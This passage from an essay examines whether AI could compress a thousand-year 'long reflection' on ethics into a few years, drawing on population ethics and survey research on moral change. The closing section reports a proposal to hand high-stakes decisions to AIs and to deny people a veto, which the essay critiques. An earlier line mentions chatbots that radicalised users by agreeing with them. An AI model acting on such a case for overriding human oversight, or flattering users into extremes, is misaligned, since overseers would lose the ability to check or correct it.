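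3. Acting on the wrong moral theory could lose most of the good that the future might contain.
4. Careful reflection tends to improve decisions.
5. AI will reflect well, and will get through more in a few years than people could in a thousand.

The third premise follows from philosophers' disagreements about population. *Totalists* judge a world by adding up everyone's welfare. *Critical-level* theorists count only how far each life is above or below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2, and one world has a thousand people with a welfare of 1 each, while another has ten people with a welfare of 50 each. The totalist scores them 1,000 and 500 and prefers the first. The critical-level theorist scores them −1,000 and 480, and thinks the first is worse than an empty world.

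The essay defends its fourth premise by arguing that anyone who doubts that more reflection would help should want less of it, since we are unlikely to be reflecting exactly the right amount already. That is a fair reply to someone who defends the present amount, but it supports only some change from that amount. A thousand years' worth of extra thought could still be too much. Language models, for example, began to change right answers to wrong ones when given very large reasoning budgets.

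The fifth premise, about time, combines the claim that AI will do an enormous amount of thinking with the claim that moral progress depends on the amount of thinking, regardless of who does it or how fast. The essay gives reasons for the first claim and mostly assumes the second.

The faster version also changes the order of events. Ord says he imagined the long reflection happening before anyone builds *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at almost any kind of thinking. He counts building it among the dangerous choices that should wait until after the reflection. Until then, people would rely on narrower tools, such as software that proves theorems. In a Deep Reflection, superintelligence does much of the reflecting, so humanity has to take the risk of building it first.

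### Awake for an hour and forty minutes

The claim about the amount of thinking comes from the 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. They estimate that once AI systems did as much research as people, total AI research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year if 2025 trends continued, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They expect this to compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

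People would not speed up with the technology. To show what this would be like for them, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 with all the same inventions, but with everybody awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would have about a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention and decide what to do about it, and would probably make more of their decisions badly.

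MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to progress fastest in fields that advance by pure reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and more slowly where it needs expensive or lengthy experiments, as in drug development. Moral philosophy seems to belong to the first group, since philosophers mostly read, think and argue. But if people also learn what matters by living under new customs and laws, some of the work would take a long time, as drug trials do.

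Even a small amount of such work would set the pace. Suppose a share f of a thousand years' reflection can't be hurried, and AI does the rest s times faster. The whole then takes

1,000 × ( f + (1 − f)/s ) years

If AI could speed up all of moral reflection 1,000 times, a thousand years of it would take one year. If 1 per cent had to go at the old speed, it would take eleven years, and if 10 per cent did, about a hundred. "A few years" is therefore a plausible estimate only if AI can speed up nearly all of moral reflection.

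### What checks a moral conclusion

In mathematics, no part of the work has to go slowly, so doing it faster need not change the conclusion. If a team of AI agents proved a famous conjecture in four days and wrote the proof in a formal language, a computer could check every step. Mathematicians would still have to confirm that the formal statement matched the question they meant to ask, but after that it wouldn't matter how long the proof had taken.

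A moral argument has no such checker. A computer could catch some mistakes by testing whether a set of moral views is consistent. But the totalist and the critical-level theorist can both be consistent and still disagree about which of two worlds is a disaster.

Agreement among several AIs is another candidate. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) suggests that governments could require the leading models from different companies to agree on a plan before anyone acts on it. This is meant to stop one company from slipping in its own values, and it might succeed. But agreement is weaker evidence that the models are right, because they learn from much the same text and could share the same mistake.

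Bentham's Bulldog also proposes asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. They could probably recognise a clever new objection. But the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study were swayed by the order and wording of hard cases, so philosophers may be unreliable judges of a reasoner that disagrees with them.

Without a way to check answers to moral questions, it is harder to make AI good at ethics and to tell whether it is. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematical problems by rewarding correct answers, but they have no equivalent for population ethics. Models' scores for moral reasoning were almost unrelated to their scores in mathematics, so a model that proves harder theorems than its predecessor may be no better at weighing one person's claim against another's.

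Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this is a hard technical problem but thinks the odds of solving it are decent. The fallback argument is that even an improved version of today's models would make better high-stakes decisions than people do. This argument is more about human failings than about moral truth, and someone could accept it without believing that the models had done a thousand years' worth of reflection.

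As a partial check, researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1750, give it a large reasoning budget, and see whether it turns against slavery. If longer reasoning reliably turned the model against slavery, thinking alone could have replaced some of the time that people took. If the model only defended slavery at greater length, something other than longer reasoning must have changed people's minds. Even a success would cover only questions whose answers we are already confident about.

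### How societies change their moral views

In 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later so few did that the national General Social Survey dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, use this example to ask whether such a change happens because people change their minds or because people with the old view die and younger people with a different view replace them.

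A method by the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh separates the two:

Δy = b₁Δt + b₂Δc

- Δy is the total change in opinion.
- Δt is the number of years between the first survey and the last.
- b₁ is how much opinion changes per year among people born in the same year.
- Δc is how much later the average respondent to the last survey was born.
- b₂ is how much opinion differs between people born one year apart.

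Suppose support for car-free city centres rises over twenty years. Among people born in the same year, support grows by 0.3 percentage points a year, and it is 0.5 points higher in each birth year than in the one before. The average respondent in the last survey was born fifteen years later than in the first. Changed minds then account for 6 points of the rise (0.3 × 20) and generational replacement for 7.5 points (0.5 × 15), for a total of 13.5.

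Suppose the same 13.5-point change had to happen in two years. Only about a year and a half's worth of replacement would occur in that time, adding 0.75 points. The other 12.75 points would have to come from people changing their minds, at about 21 times the earlier rate. Better arguments might speed up changes of mind, but replacement depends on births and deaths.

*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) applied the method to one of the fastest moral changes on record. The share of Americans who said sex between adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018. The table shows how many percentage points each process added.

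| Period | People changing their minds | Generational replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | 4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | 21.0 | 8.2 |

Replacement never added much more than half a point a year. At first, people changing their minds cancelled out that gain, but in the last period it added about 1.3 points a year. These estimates are approximate because the method can't fully separate the effects of ageing from those of replacement and changed minds. Still, they show that living people can revise a moral view within a couple of decades.

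Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest that the acceleration happened because campaigners and the media began to treat the question as one of civil rights instead of religious morality, more people had openly gay friends and colleagues, and states began to allow same-sex marriage. The survey can't show how much each change contributed. An AI could think of a new way to frame a debate in seconds, but it can't give millions of people years of experience working with a gay colleague.

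Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 General Social Survey questions that the same people answered three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They compared two explanations of why people's answers vary. In the *active updating model*, each answer starts from the previous one, so a change lasts until something else changes it. In the *settled dispositions model*, each person has a fixed tendency, and their answers vary around it.

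The third answer helps distinguish the two models. If Ben rates the car ban at 4 out of 10 in the first survey and 8 in the second, the active updating model predicts roughly 8 in the third. The settled dispositions model predicts roughly 6, because under that model both earlier answers are equally good evidence of his usual opinion.

In a second analysis of the same surveys, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) found that the settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of 536 comparisons and active updating in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. Only three items, none of them a moral opinion, favoured active updating in every group of respondents: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars. The way opinions faded after the Dallas weekend is also consistent with the settled model.

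Each person's answers covered only four years, though, which might miss slow change. Two papers suggest that lasting change in adults is common but small. *Change in personal culture over the life course* used longer surveys from five countries and found that lasting changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* reached a similar conclusion from 609 survey items.

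If much moral change depends on a new generation growing up, a few years of AI reflection can't reproduce it in people who are already alive. The AI could reach its own conclusions sooner, since a developer can train a new model from scratch, without old habits. But it would then reach them decades before most people were ready to accept them.

It is also unclear how much of the slow process was reflection. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, Hanson looks back on the moral changes of a lifetime, including the decline of religion and patriotism and the growing acceptance of homosexuality. He writes that the arguments people now give for the new values were familiar decades ago, when people rejected them. He thinks we copy our values from prestigious people around us.

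This evidence comes from one person's memory, and an argument that fails with one audience can succeed with their children, or with the same people after new experiences. But if Hanson is mostly right, a reflection based on arguments would reach different conclusions than another thousand years of history would. That difference wouldn't count against the reflection, because we have no special reason to think that values spread by imitation are correct.

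### Conclusions that depend on the order of reading

Two careful people can read the same books in a different order and reach opposite conclusions without either making a logical mistake. Suppose one first reads that adding a happy person always makes the world better, and agrees. She then learns that this commits her to the *repugnant conclusion*, that a huge population of barely happy people is better than a smaller population of very happy ones. She accepts it reluctantly. Her friend reads about the repugnant conclusion first, finds it absurd, and rejects the principle that leads to it.

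A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* thinks that any reflection on ethics is *path dependent*. Someone who tries to learn everything relevant has to start somewhere, whether with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy, and each book affects how they understand the next. Greater intelligence may not fix this, because it is hard even to define a fair hearing for every idea regardless of when someone encounters it.

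Another commenter replies that several end points may be legitimate. On this view, people partly create their values as they reflect, so two different results can both be all right as long as neither process went obviously wrong, for instance by ending in a cult. That answer is easier to accept for one person's life than for a single decision about everyone's future.

Path dependence is no reason to prefer slow reflection, since humanity's own history took only one of many possible routes. Speed may help, because an AI could read the same library in two hundred different orders and compare the results to see which conclusions depend on the order. Those that do would be a poor basis for anything irreversible. But all two hundred runs would start from the same trained model, so comparing them couldn't reveal a bias the model had before it started reading.

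### Mistakes that thinking doesn't correct

A reader commenting on *For A Deep Reflection* worries that the longer people reason without checking the result against the world, the more likely they are to end up badly wrong, because any step of an argument may contain an error. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, a hundred-step argument has only a 37 per cent chance of having no errors.

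Rechecking helps a great deal. If a second reasoner catches nine out of ten errors, the chance that the whole chain is right rises to about 90 per cent, and AI can recheck with little effort. But a second reasoner who shares a false assumption with the first will not catch it. The commenter on path dependence describes a teenager who is sure they want to be a doctor, trains for ten years and hates the job within a month. More thinking at sixteen might not have shown the teenager that they would hate it.

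Expanding into space while still reflecting, as the reader suggests, would let people learn from what happens. But it gives up much of what the pause is meant to protect, because a bad way of settling the galaxy may be impossible to undo. Trying out new values on a small scale would be safer, but it would still happen at human speed. A community that wants to know how children turn out under a new way of raising them has to wait for them to grow up.

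Dai argues that human flaws are a bigger problem than lack of time to think. People are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are. They use morality to compete for status, and flattery or a plausible theory can easily mislead them. Dai thinks these flaws would be hard to fix even with AI's help. AI could also make people easier to mislead, since some chatbots have already made people more extreme by agreeing with them.

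He is hopeful because people have somehow made progress on these flaws over a very long time. He calls this progress mysterious, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to speed it up, because without knowing what caused it, nobody can tell which parts of the slow process are safe to leave out.

One commenter attributes moral progress to technology, arguing that machines made slavery less useful to the rich and television made it riskier for famous people to behave badly in public. If that is right, faster technology might improve behaviour without any reflection, but the improvement would last only as long as behaving well required little sacrifice. The commenter points out that most people say they oppose cruelty to animals but keep buying products that involve it.

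Ord largely agrees with Dai's list of flaws and regards fixing them as part of the long reflection, but the two disagree about the order. Ord would first make humanity safe and then reflect. Dai doubts that people can be safe before they have fixed these flaws, because overconfidence might lead them to end the reflection early.

### Keeping everyone waiting

A long reflection works only if nobody acts before it is over. Hanson, who cites a critique by Felix Stocker, thinks this would require something close to a world government. Many small choices about technology, work and family add up within decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing that for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war. People might also grow used to a static world. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

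Ord calls the charge that society would have to freeze a straw man. The proposal is to delay a few radical steps, such as building superintelligence and settling the galaxy, until people have shown that the risk is low or unavoidable, while ordinary change continues. This answers the charge, but even a ban on one technology has to hold everywhere for as long as the reflection lasts.

A shorter pause for reflection is more likely to last as long as it needs to. If a pause has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 95 per cent chance of surviving for five years and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving for a thousand. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need an annual risk of about 0.01 per cent. This is why Ord wants safety to come first, and why people who doubt that the world will ever be that safe find a reflection of a few years attractive.

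### Letting AI decide

Even if AI finished reflecting in a few years, people would still have only an hour and forty minutes to understand its conclusions and act on them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect how fast AI transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI's capabilities. Bentham's Bulldog proposes to remove this bottleneck by handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on morality and change their values when they find good reasons to. These AIs could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with events.

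On this view, it wouldn't be enough for an AI to give advice, because people rarely act on moral conclusions they find strange or inconvenient. If it told them that the suffering of wild animals was a catastrophe, most would ignore it. The view also holds that giving people a veto would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But anyone can check Carlsen's judgment by seeing whether he wins, and people have no comparable way to check whether an AI that recommends something appalling to nearly everyone has discovered a moral truth or made a mistake.

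The proposal sets conditions for the handover. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't hiding other motives. The AIs should be excellent philosophers with stable preferences, and willing to keep revising their values. They should also have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. Most of these conditions are sensible, but running a company well would show little about an AI's judgment on population ethics.

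The AIs would pursue moral truths if they exist, and otherwise act on a compromise among the views people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of humanity would end up as totalists, totalism would get half the votes in an imaginary parliament of theories. To find this compromise, the AIs would have to predict where people's reflection would lead. Models have done badly at much easier predictions of this kind, such as the South Korean panel's verdict on nuclear reactors.

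People could reduce the risk of getting stuck with a bad result by keeping control of the solar system and leaving distant resources to the AIs. Bentham's Bulldog would also like a legal process that lets people take back control after an early handover. But people, still working at human speed, would have to notice that something had gone wrong before the AIs' decisions became irreversible.
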